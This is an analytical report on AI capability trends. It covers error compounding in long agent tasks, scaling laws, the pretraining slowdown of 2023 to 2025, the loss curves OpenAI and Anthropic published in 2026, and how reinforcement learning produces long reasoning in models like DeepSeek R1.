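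Reasoning had a larger effect. In another version, the researchers gave all the words at once and looked for the longest list that a model could add correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, no model managed more than six words, though some had hundreds of billions of parameters. With reasoning, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would have been about 99.99% accurate per step and Gemini about 99.8%, so a gap of less than a fifth of a percentage point would account for an 18-fold difference in length.

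Adding up numbers is a narrow test, and an agent could use a calculator for it. The researchers also counted any error as a failure, but in real work agents can often notice and undo their mistakes. They consider success on their task necessary but not sufficient for success on long real tasks.

### Are errors independent?

In the experiment, models became less accurate as the task went on, partly because the text they had to process grew longer. To test whether earlier errors also contributed, Sinha and colleagues replaced some of the model's earlier answers with wrong ones. The more errors they inserted, the worse the model did at turn 100, even though each turn needed only one simple addition. Models with more than 200 billion parameters coped well with long text when all the earlier answers were correct, but earlier errors still made them less accurate. Earlier errors did not have this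 effect on Qwen3 models trained to reason.

The evidence is mixed on more realistic tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant failure rate per minute of human task time fitted METR's results reasonably well. Under this model, the 80% time horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, but METR estimated roughly a fifth in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

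Hamilton (2026) then fitted a curve that allows the failure rate to change during a task. Its shape parameter is 1 for a constant rate and below 1 for a falling one. The parameter was between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people, which suggests that a model or person that gets through the early part of a task is less likely to fail later. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted this and gave up the assumption of a constant rate. He also pointed out that Hamilton's curve gives a 99% time horizon a twentieth as long as METR's curve does, though both fit the data about equally well.

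But the failure rate can fall across many tasks without falling within any of them. Suppose half the tasks have a 1% chance of failure at each step and the other half have a 10% chance. The average starts at 5.5%. After 20 steps, most attempts at the hard tasks have failed, so the average among the remaining attempts is about 2.2%, although no task has become easier. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that time-horizon curves like METR's can never rule out a failure rate that rises within each task.

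Zhao also tested directly whether early steps are equally hard in short and long tasks. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, worked through chains of arithmetic in which every step used the previous result. Each of 100 problems came in a 24-step version and a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps. The model got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts at the short version, but only 573 of 800 at the long one. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger gap on longer chains. Much of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. Neither task resembled an agent's work, but the result shows that a model's accuracy per step can vary with the length of the task.

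The compounding argument still holds if the failure rate changes during a task, but the size of the effect depends on how it changes. If the rate is constant, halving it doubles the length of task that a model can complete half the time. If the rate rises in proportion to progress through the task, halving it throughout increases that length by only 41%. If the rate falls with a shape parameter of 0.6, halving it throughout makes the length about 3.2 times greater. Small gains in accuracy help in all three cases, but the table's figures of 69 and 693 steps are illustrative and are not a sound basis for forecasting what agents will do.

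### What the scaling law implies about a wall

Under the scaling law, loss keeps falling toward *E* as compute grows, but never reaches it at any finite amount. Each tenfold increase in balanced compute removes a third of the remaining reducible loss. *E* also does not limit how useful a model can be, since o3 is more useful than GPT-4o at almost the same loss.

Progress could slow sharply even if the law held, if developers ran short of text, money or power and stopped multiplying their inputs. In news reports this might look much like a method that had stopped working, but it would call for a different remedy. More power stations, for example, would help with a shortage of electricity.

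The law also describes only one training recipe at a time. A more efficient recipe can change the law's constants, and the law does not cover the returns to RL or longer reasoning. Developers therefore have a reason to look for a new method, but they cannot use the law to predict whether they will find one.

Even for a fixed recipe, data from existing training runs may not be enough to predict how larger runs will perform. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, fitted the Chinchilla formula to four published sets of training runs in the standard way. They then searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well, and compared the predictions at 300 times the largest run's compute. The predicted compute needed to reach the same loss differed 14-fold to 146-fold, depending on the dataset. Part of the spread came from imperfect fitting, but in an artificial example,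 two fits within 1% of the best possible one still differed about 75-fold. A developer whose largest run falls short of its forecast may therefore have picked the wrong one of several equally good fits, rather than reached the limit of the method.

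## Pretraining: the slowdown of 2023 to 2025 and the faster gains of 2026

OpenAI had a shortfall of this kind in 2024, when the model it had planned as GPT-4's successor improved less than it had hoped. The loss of its base models barely changed from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025, then fell steeply during 2026. OpenAI published these losses on 22 November 2026. Anthropic published its own twelve days later, and they had fallen more evenly. Outsiders can now compare reports of a slowdown with the companies' own measurements.

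### The reports of November 2024

According to The Information, Altman told OpenAI staff that Orion, the model intended to follow GPT-4, matched GPT-4 after only a fifth of its training. But employees who tried the later version found that it improved on GPT-4 much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and one said that Orion might not beat earlier models at coding.

Bloomberg described similar trouble at three companies. As of late summer, Orion had not met OpenAI's targets, partly because it did poorly on coding questions unlike those in its training data. Google's next version of Gemini was falling short of internal expectations. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus did better on tests than the older Opus, but by less than the company had expected given its size and running costs.

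Both outlets relied on anonymous sources. They reported that progress had continued, since Orion and Claude 3.5 Opus were both better than their predecessors, but that the improvements were too small.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, disputed the story about Claude 3.5 Opus in December 2024. It said that Anthropic had finished training the model, that its performance was in line with scaling laws, and that Anthropic kept it in-house because it was more valuable for training other models. Opus generated training data and helped grade answers for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which improved considerably without costing much more to run.

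Amodei contradicted part of this in January 2025, writing that no larger or more expensive model was involved in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic had released two versions under that name, in June and October 2024, and it is unclear whether he meant both. Bloomberg and SemiAnalysis agree that Anthropic had a larger and better model that it did not sell. They disagree about whether that model met its forecast, which is hard for outsiders to judge without knowing the forecast.

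### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, said its pretraining used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4's. The table compares GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, and o3-mini, a small reasoning model released four weeks earlier.

| Test, as OpenAI reported it | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
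|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science questions) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |

The extra pretraining had worked, since GPT-4.5 was clearly better than GPT-4o and had a lower loss on OpenAI's test (0.876 against 0.904). But a much smaller model with reasoning training scored higher than GPT-4.5 on all three tests. GPT-4.5 also cost developers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 30 and 15 times GPT-4o's prices. OpenAI withdrew it from its API in July 2025.

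Weights & Biases, a company that makes tools for training models, reports that the team that trained GPT-4.5 insisted on loss and perplexity, rather than benchmarks, as its core measures and regarded pretraining as compression. In this view, even a small fall in loss can change a model's behaviour disproportionately. GPT-4.5 gives this some support, since its loss was only 3% lower than GPT-4o's, but the difference in loss would have mattered little to a customer comparing GPT-4.5 with o3-mini.

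### Why pretraining slowed

**Scarce data.** The Information gave a shrinking supply of good new text as one reason for Orion's disappointing results. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of openly published training recipes and public text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025. The newer data cut the compute needed for a given benchmark score 12-fold, while the newer recipes cut it 3.7-fold. They argue that the main driver of pretraining progress will stall if synthetic data cannot extend the supply, because "we're not generating more internet", though they have no active reason to think this is happening. They also doubt that careful data selection matters as much for large models as for small ones, because large models have room to learn from low-quality text.

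A shortage of data does not explain the whole slowdown well. Anthropic could draw on the same public web as OpenAI, and its loss kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. OpenAI's loss then fell sharply in 2026, when there was hardly more human writing than a year before. Either OpenAI learned to use its data better, or it made good synthetic data, or a lack of data had not been holding it back.

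**Failed training runs.** The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2024 that OpenAI had made at least two large training runs for Orion and had run into new problems each time. It put the computing cost of a six-month run at around half a billion dollars, so a company can afford few failures. Reuters had reported that the largest runs were prone to hardware failures and that researchers might not learn how good a model was until the end. SemiAnalysis, which had argued in 2024 that scaling was still working, wrote in November 2025 that OpenAI had not completed a successful full-scale pretraining run for a widely deployed new model since GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 came after GPT-4o and fits this claim only because few people could afford to use it.

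**Compute for serving large models.** A larger model uses more compute for every answer and for every attempt during RL, so developers often train smaller models on more text than is optimal under the scaling law. Patel and Han say leading models use up to 100 times the optimal amount for their size. These models have a higher loss than larger ones trained with the same compute, so some of the flatness in loss came from a commercial choice to train smaller models.

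Raschka says that pretraining never plateaued but was "boring", and that most of the attention went to the software around agents and to RL on automatically graded problems. The losses of OpenAI's models partly support this. GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of 0.904 and o3 has 0.902, which suggests that OpenAI was doing new RL on much the same base model. If a company doesn't release a better base model, its loss curve will be flat, regardless of what a better one would have achieved.

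The last three explanations reinforce one another. A developer with an expensive large model, a history of troubled runs and a cheap new method that works would sensibly put more money into the new method. These explanations also fit the difference between OpenAI and Anthropic better than a shortage that affected everyone. Google's experience also supports them. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, credited better pretraining for part of a jump as large as any the team had seen, and wrote that there were "no walls in sight". Google has not published its training losses, so this rests on his word.

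### OpenAI's losses

OpenAI measured the loss of 13 base models on a fixed sample of code kept out of their training data. The table gives the figures for several of them, as reported by overfeed.news and by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The last column uses *e*^−loss to convert each loss to the probability that the model typically gave the actual next token.

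| Model | Released | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the actual token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 42% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 41% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased internal model | (November 2026) | 0.732 | 48% |

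Mowshowitz sees little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart, and says improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. He notes that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar losses. GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, so OpenAI took 14 months to match the loss of GPT-4.5, which was too expensive for most users. All improvement beyond that loss came in the next seven months.

### METR's two lines

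Cotra and colleagues fitted their two joined lines to the points by adjusting the lines' height and slopes and the date of the break. In the best fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. At the later rate, OpenAI's models would improve as much in under two months as they previously had in a year. METR left the unreleased model out of the fit.

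The procedure adjusts four numbers to fit about a dozen points, and the steeper line covers only nine months. METR therefore gives a wide range for the acceleration, roughly four to ten times depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

Loss also fell unevenly over the period the earlier line covers. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, it fell by about 0.08 in at most 15 months, or at least 0.06 a year. That drop is slightly larger than the whole fall along METR's line between late 2022 and early 2026. From GPT-4 to o3, loss fell by only 0.008 in 25 months, or about 0.004 a year. The 2026 rate is about 40 times as fast as the rate from GPT-4 to o3, but the acceleration is much smaller when measured against the rate from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

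Loss may have been falling slowly until something new happened in 2026, or it may have been falling fairly quickly all along, apart from an unusual pause between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A steady fall of 0.041 a year from GPT-4 would have brought OpenAI to the same loss in November 2026. Forecasts depend heavily on which description is right, because the pace of 2026 would be a new normal in the first case and partly catching up in the second.

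Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when loss reaches a window of about 0.68 to 0.70. If loss kept falling by 0.156 a year from GPT-6.2 Astra's level, OpenAI's released models would enter that window in April 2027 and reach the bottom of it by late May. At 0.041 a year, they would enter it in May 2028 and reach the bottom that November. At 0.022 a year, they would not enter it until late 2029. OpenAI's next few releases should show which rate is closest.

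### Anthropic's loss curve

Kaplan published Anthropic's losses in response to Pachocki. These are some of the values, again as reported by 机器之心:

| Model | Date | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Early 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 |
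| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 |
| Internal models | August, September and November 2026 | 0.238, 0.231 and 0.225 |

Anthropic's losses are much lower than OpenAI's, but this does not mean its models predict text better. As Faisal notes, only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. Comparing percentage changes would not help either, because nobody outside the companies knows how much of each loss comes from unpredictable text.

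Anthropic also had a flat period, but it lasted about eight months, compared with nearly three years for OpenAI. Three Sonnet models in a row had a loss of 0.279, which helps explain why Anthropic's progress, like OpenAI's, could look stalled at the end of 2024.

The change in 2026 is also less clear. 机器之心 describes the curve as turning sharply downwards that year, but loss had already fallen by an average of 0.020 a year between Claude 1 and Mythos Preview. It then fell by a total of 0.013 between Mythos Preview and Fable 5.2. That is about 0.031 a year if Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in September, as 机器之心 says, or 0.022 a year if it did so in November, as Epoch AI reported. Either way, the change is small compared with OpenAI's. The acceleration is easier to see in the internal models, where loss fell by 0.013 from August to November, or about 0.05 a year, but three models in three months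 are weak evidence of a trend.

Internal and released models should be plotted on separate lines, because a developer may use a model for months before releasing it. Anthropic's internal model from August, for example, already had almost the same loss as Fable 5.2, which came out later. A line that starts with released models and ends with internal ones makes loss appear to fall faster than it did.

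According to Techkoll, METR thinks that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but that the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's. METR suggests that part of the contrast comes from the years before, when OpenAI's loss was relatively flat and Anthropic's kept falling. This supports describing OpenAI's curve as a pause followed by a recovery. If some new cause had made pretraining several times more productive everywhere, Anthropic's released models should show a stronger change than they do.

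### Could the break be an artefact?

Mowshowitz reports two worries about OpenAI's figures. The held-out sample is small, as OpenAI admits, and the philosopher Toby Ord thinks the shape of the graph may come from the way OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts that Ord is right but accepts that he could be.

The size of the sample is the lesser problem. OpenAI tested all its models on the same code, so an unusually easy sample would lower every score but leave the differences between models mostly intact. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the sample has 100,000 tokens and the difference between two models varies from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the tokens were independent, the standard error of the average difference would be about 0.0016. The real error would be larger because neighbouring tokens in a program are not independent, but the fall from o3 to GPT-6.2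 Astra is 0.141, almost 90 times 0.0016.

A change of tokenizer could distort the curve more. OpenAI switched from the cl100k tokenizer to o200k between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the published losses may not correct for this. The new tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it tends to split text into fewer tokens, which raises the average loss per token.

For example, if o200k split OpenAI's test code into 5% fewer tokens, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be equivalent to about 0.859 on GPT-4's scale, and the apparent gain of 0.006 would really be about 0.05. Progress from 2023 to 2025 would then have been faster than it appears, and the speedup in 2026 would be less sharp.

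That change happened in 2024, so it can't account for the fall in 2026. Another new tokenizer would have had to split the same code into nearly 19% more tokens to produce the whole fall from 0.902 to 0.761 without any improvement in prediction. Developers have a reason to avoid this, because longer sequences take more compute to process.

Ord's more specific criticism is that OpenAI measured loss on code while training its models with an increasing emphasis on code. A model that has seen more programs will predict programs better, even if it predicts nothing else better. This objection is serious because a fall in loss on code would then exaggerate the general improvement.

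Ivanov has the best available reply. He measured the losses of open-weight models on code, web text and a miscellaneous collection, using only text written after the models' training data ended, and adjusted the losses so they did not depend on the tokenizer. The losses on the three kinds of text correlated strongly, and his estimate of how fast capability improves at a fixed loss hardly changed when he switched between them.

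This makes Ord's explanation less likely but does not rule it out. Ivanov tested other companies' models, and OpenAI may have shifted its training towards code more abruptly than they did. He also reports that losses on individual datasets did not always correlate as strongly as losses on the mixtures, and OpenAI used a single codebase. OpenAI could largely settle the question by publishing the same 13 losses on ordinary prose.

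According to 机器之心, Kaplan lists several training choices that make a base model's loss look worse without weakening the model that comes out of RL. A developer can change how it lowers the learning rate at the end of training, add a second training objective, or format the test text differently from the training text. Kaplan worries that developers who must keep loss above a set limit will use these choices to do so. But developers could also make them for unrelated reasons, and some models from the flat period may have had worse losses as a result.

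None of these objections seems able to account for the whole 0.141 fall in loss, but together they could easily change its size. The claim that loss is falling seven times faster is much less certain than the claim that it is falling faster.

### Delayed research and unused compute

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a page of comments on the forum LessWrong, offers an explanation that needs no new cause of rapid progress. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model with the internal name Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from around March 2026, close to the break that METR found. During the same two years, gw says, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining, while it kept gaining access to more compute.

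According to gw, OpenAI first fixed its problems with large training runs, then applied two years of ordinary improvements together and used the compute that had become available in the meantime. Spud and GPT-6.2 are five to six months apart by gw's estimate, and outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months. That leaves time for a few successive increases in scale if the runs overlapped.

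gw does not claim that this is definitely true, but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat" and says METR was wrong to leave it out of its report. The account has a good deal in its favour. It explains why the break came when it did, and why OpenAI's curve has a much sharper one than Anthropic's. It also agrees with the reports from 2024 and 2025 of troubled runs. Its weakest support is Brockman's remark, since a company president has every reason to describe a new model as the product of long work.

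A backlog of unused improvements can also make progress temporarily faster. Suppose a company develops improvements each year that would lower loss by 0.04, but cannot use them for two years. In the third year it applies all three years' improvements, and loss falls by 0.12. The next year, loss falls by only 0.04. A forecast based on the third year would predict progress three times too fast.

gw's account therefore implies that OpenAI's losses will soon fall more slowly. The unreleased model does not yet show this. It has a loss 0.029 below GPT-6.2 Astra's, about as much as METR's steeper line gives in ten weeks, so a release by late January 2027 would keep OpenAI on that line. If OpenAI's losses are still falling at about 0.15 a year at the end of 2027, two years of delayed research will no longer be an adequate explanation.

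If gw is right, pretraining would still have produced gains that many people in 2024 thought it no longer could. Much of the gain would have come from many small improvements and a larger budget rather than a single discovery. The lesson for anyone waiting for the next method would be that an old one can look exhausted for two years because a company is having trouble using it.

### Why capability indices show no break

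Neither the ECI nor METR's own equivalent, the METR Capability Index (MCI), has a break at the date when OpenAI's base models may have begun to improve several times faster. If they did, one would expect OpenAI's finished models to improve faster too. METR expected something similar, because it thinks base-model loss probably reflects at least some aspects of intelligence.

The discrepancy is large, by a rough calculation using figures from Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points more than GPT-4o with a loss 0.028 lower, and neither was a reasoning model. At the same ratio, the 0.141 fall in loss from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra should have added about 50 points from pretraining alone. Astra scores 176.4 and o3 scores 149, so the total gain was about 27 points, including everything that 19 months of further RL contributed. One pair of models is weak evidence for the ratio,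 but even half that ratio would leave almost nothing for RL to have added.

On 5 December 2026, the METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich published a possible explanation. According to Techkoll's summary, models differ in how good their base model is and in how well they use additional output tokens, such as those in a long chain of reasoning. Better use of tokens can raise benchmark scores while the base model's loss hardly changes. The balance between these two kinds of progress has shifted over time in OpenAI's models. The ECI and the MCI let models use output tokens flexibly, so they measure both kinds together.

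Suppose a hypothetical index gained 15 points a year before 2026, with 2 from better base models and 13 from better use of tokens. If the contributions then changed to 11 and 4, the index would still gain 15 points a year, even though loss would suddenly start falling much faster.

In a late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running LessWrong page, nostalgebraist points out that the ECI scores of OpenAI's best models began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Anthropic's scores sped up similarly in late 2025. OpenAI's loss was flat when its scores sped up, and began improving faster about a year and a half later. This gap could arise if two separate abilities were improving at different times.

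However, the hypothesis is consistent with the index showing no break only if gains from using tokens slowed at about the time that gains from pretraining sped up. That could be a coincidence, or it could have happened because OpenAI moved compute and staff from one to the other. Another possible reason is that the benefits of a better base model and a longer chain of reasoning partly overlap. If a model can already solve a problem by writing out 50 steps, a better base model may let it reach the answer in five without raising its score.

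Some evidence supports this last possibility. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI found that as loss fell, its models could do a wider range of tasks without a chain of reasoning. Much of that improvement would not show up in an index that lets every model reason at length. Giving old and new models the same tasks with a small fixed limit on output tokens would also test METR's hypothesis directly. If the hypothesis is right, the scores of OpenAI's models should rise faster from early 2026.

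Part of the discrepancy may come from how benchmarks are scored. Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) studied five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and found that each step in turning a model's probabilities into a score weakens the relationship with scale. Suppose a model's probability for the right answer rises from 30% to 40%, but its probability for one wrong answer rises from 25% to 45%. The model was marked right before and is now marked wrong, even though it gives the right answer a higher probability. This makes scores on individual benchmarks hard to forecast from loss. It is a less convincing explanation for an index that combines dozens of benchmarks, because many of these reversals should average out.

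METR describes its notes as unfinished research that has had less review than its reports and may not represent the whole organisation's view. Ord's objection is also still a possible explanation. If OpenAI's loss fell mainly because its models had seen more code, there would be less general improvement for the indices to measure and a smaller discrepancy to explain.

### Is scaling reaching its limits?

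The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a long-term project at Stanford University, said in its November 2026 report that scaling is reaching limits. OpenAI published its pretraining losses the same month. Whether those losses contradict the report's claim depends on what "scaling" means.

The statement is wrong on this evidence if it means pretraining as a source of progress. OpenAI's loss fell more between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra than between GPT-3.5 and o3, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have unreleased models with even lower losses. Even if Ord is right about code, Anthropic's released models improved at least as fast in 2026 as over the previous three years. Neither company's curve shows the smaller gains that a limit would produce.

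These curves cannot show whether larger training runs bring smaller gains, because they plot loss against date. Raschka asks for the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis. A company could lower its loss from 0.90 to 0.76 by using 100 times as much compute with an old recipe, or by using the same compute with much better data and algorithms. The two would look identical on OpenAI's graph, but scaling would have produced the gain only in the first case.

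The limited evidence about compute suggests that better recipes produced much of the improvement in Anthropic's models. Kaplan says that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, less than outsiders had assumed. This is equally consistent with strongly diminishing returns to larger runs and with Anthropic having had no need to test for them, because it could stay at the frontier without very large runs. To support AI100's statement, someone would have to train models of increasing size with one up-to-date recipe and show that loss fell by less than the scaling law implies. Neither company has published such a series.

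AI100 could also have meant that scaling will never produce a particular ability, such as learning as efficiently as people do. Sutskever holds such a view, and a falling loss on OpenAI's code is not evidence against it.

Future loss curves will be harder to interpret because companies have begun to slow down on purpose. Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next leading model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. If Anthropic's loss is flat in early 2027, some people will probably attribute it to another technical limit rather than to the delay.

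## Reasoning models: what they added and how far the method scales

The loss of OpenAI's base models barely changed between 2023 and late 2025, but its finished models improved greatly, mostly because OpenAI trained them to reason at length before answering. Reasoning is the clearest case where an expected new method did arrive. Every model that has topped the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since December 2024 uses it. But scaling reinforcement learning and long reasoning also takes more compute, and researchers disagree about how much further they can scale.

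### How RL produces long reasoning

OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. Its announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs*, reported that GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and that o1 solved 74%. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning but did not publish its training recipe. The Chinese developer DeepSeek published one with its model R1 in January 2025, so R1 is the standard example of how the method works.

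DeepSeek began with the base model of DeepSeek-V3. For a first version, R1-Zero, it applied RL directly, without showing the model any worked solutions. The training repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several attempts at a problem with a known answer. Each attempt contains some reasoning and a final answer.
2. A program gives an attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For programming problems, it runs tests on the code. A smaller reward covers the format, but nothing grades the quality of the reasoning.
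3. The training procedure compares each attempt with the others at the same problem. Attempt *i* gets the advantage (*r*ᵢ − mean) / standard deviation, where *r*ᵢ is its reward.
4. The procedure makes every token in attempts with a positive advantage slightly more likely, and every token in the rest slightly less likely.

Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at a problem and four are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all 16 attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. RL of this kind therefore needs a base model that sometimes succeeds.

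R1-Zero's reasoning grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, even though DeepSeek did not reward length. This is probably because habits such as checking a result or trying another approach take extra tokens and make a correct answer more likely. Suppose a model checks its work in 10% of attempts, and checking raises its chance of success from 20% to 40%. Checking then appears in 18% of the successful attempts, so reinforcing those attempts makes it more common, and after many rounds the model checks its work routinely.

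R1-Zero's score on the AIME rose from 15.6% to more than 70%. The model's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so for R1 DeepSeek first trained the base model on a few thousand readable examples. It then ran RL and used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 good solutions. It trained on those and 200,000 examples of other tasks, then ran RL again.

Epoch AI estimates that the extra RL training took about 6 × 10^23 operations, less than a fifth of the 3.3 × 10^24 that DeepSeek had used for pretraining. DeepSeek could also use R1 to train smaller models. An open model with 32 billion parameters reached 47% on the AIME when DeepSeek trained it with RL directly, but 73% when DeepSeek trained it on R1's solutions instead.

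### Why accuracy follows the logarithm of thinking time

OpenAI's announcement of o1 included two charts of accuracy on the AIME, one varying the compute used for RL and the other the compute used for answering. In both, accuracy rose by roughly the same amount each time compute grew by the same factor. OpenAI's o3, demonstrated in December 2024, showed a similar pattern on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. It scored 75.7% within a compute budget of $10,000 and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute.

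A simple calculation shows why each multiple of thinking time might improve results by about the same amount. Suppose a model has a fixed chance *p* of solving a problem in one attempt, and can recognise a right answer. After *k* independent attempts, its chance of having solved the problem is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. That probability stays near zero until *k* approaches 1/*p*, then climbs quickly. A problem with a 1% chance of being solved in one attempt needs around a hundred attempts, and one with a 0.1% chance needs around a thousand.

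Suppose a test contains problems of very different difficulty, with *p* spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 in 10,000 to 1. Each tenfold increase in attempts then makes roughly the same number of additional problems likely to be solved.

| Attempts per problem | Problems solved | Gain from the last tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | |
| 10 | 32% | 21 points |
| 100 | 56% | 24 points |
| 1,000 | 80% | 24 points |
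| 10,000 | 98% | 17 points |

A long chain of reasoning is more efficient than separate attempts, because the model can build on what it has already found. But a long chain can produce the same straight line if the problems in a test vary widely in how much thinking they need.

The straight line therefore depends partly on which problems are in the test. The line bends once most of them are solved, and it would bend early if they were all about equally hard. Extra thinking doesn't help with a problem whose *p* is zero.

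### How much reasoning added

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, so comparing them gives an unusually clean measure of what later training and longer thinking added. GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's in-house index and o3 scores 149, a gain of 22 points. On Epoch AI's public index the gain is 18 points, which OpenAI achieved in eleven months. At the pace of models without reasoning training, that gain would have taken almost three years.

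Anthropic's models show a smaller gain. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which have nearly equal losses, score 130, 133 and 140 on the in-house index. Only 3.7 Sonnet could reason at length, so 3 points of the 10-point gain came before reasoning.

The comparison of GPT-4o with o3 has the same problem, since everything OpenAI learned about post-training in those eleven months counts as a gain from reasoning. A better test compares models with and without long reasoning that the same company released at about the same time. The table uses scores from Epoch AI's September 2026 data.

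| Developer | Without long reasoning | With long reasoning | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o (Nov 2024), 129.4 | o1 (Dec 2024), 142.7 | 13.3 |
| DeepSeek | V3 (Dec 2024), 133.1 | R1 (Jan 2025), 139.7 | 6.6 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash (Dec 2024), 135.2 | Flash Thinking (Jan 2025), 136.2 | 1.0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 (Apr 2025), 137.5 | o3 (Apr 2025), 147.1 | 9.5 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B Instruct (Jul 2025), 139.0 | Qwen3-235B Thinking (Jul 2025), 144.8 | 5.7 |

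The average gap is about seven points, or a little over a year of progress at the old pace. Each score is uncertain by several points, and the pairs are imperfect. DeepSeek, for example, had used an early R1 model to help train V3, which narrows the gap between V3 and R1.

The 18-point estimate depends most on the comparison between GPT-4.1 and o3. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) guesses that OpenAI built o3 on GPT-4.1's base model, which was only slightly better than GPT-4o's. If so, GPT-4.1 had already made about half of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 without reasoning at length. But OpenAI may have trained GPT-4.1 on the output of its reasoning models, in which case some of that half also came from reasoning.

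METR's time horizons also rose tenfold, from 9 minutes for GPT-4o to 91 for o3, at nearly the same loss. But the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no reasoning training, had a horizon of 30 minutes, longer than o1-preview's 22. DeepSeek's horizon rose only from 18 minutes for V3 to 27 for R1. Long reasoning helps with agents' tasks, but training a model to use tools and carry out work in many steps can also help a lot.

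### When the trend broke

A jump of seven points would not by itself change the long-run pace. To test whether the pace changed, Epoch AI fitted one straight line to the record-setting reasoning models released since September 2024 and another to the record-setting non-reasoning models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. The reasoning line rises by 14 ECI points a year and the non-reasoning line by 6. When o1-preview came out, the reasoning line was already 4.7 points higher, equivalent to about nine months of progress along the non-reasoning line.

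In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI dated the change to 8 April 2024, five months before o1-preview. Epoch used data up to December 2025 and found that progress rose from 8.3 points a year to 15.5. The 90% interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, so it excludes the release of the first reasoning model. If that date is right, something other than that model must have started the acceleration.

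However, this analysis required the two lines to meet. If a new method causes a sudden jump and then a steeper trend, joined lines cannot show the jump, so the best fit starts the steeper line too early. When the two lines are fitted separately and extended backwards, they cross in early February 2024, seven months before any company had released a reasoning model. The analysis could therefore easily have placed a September break in April.

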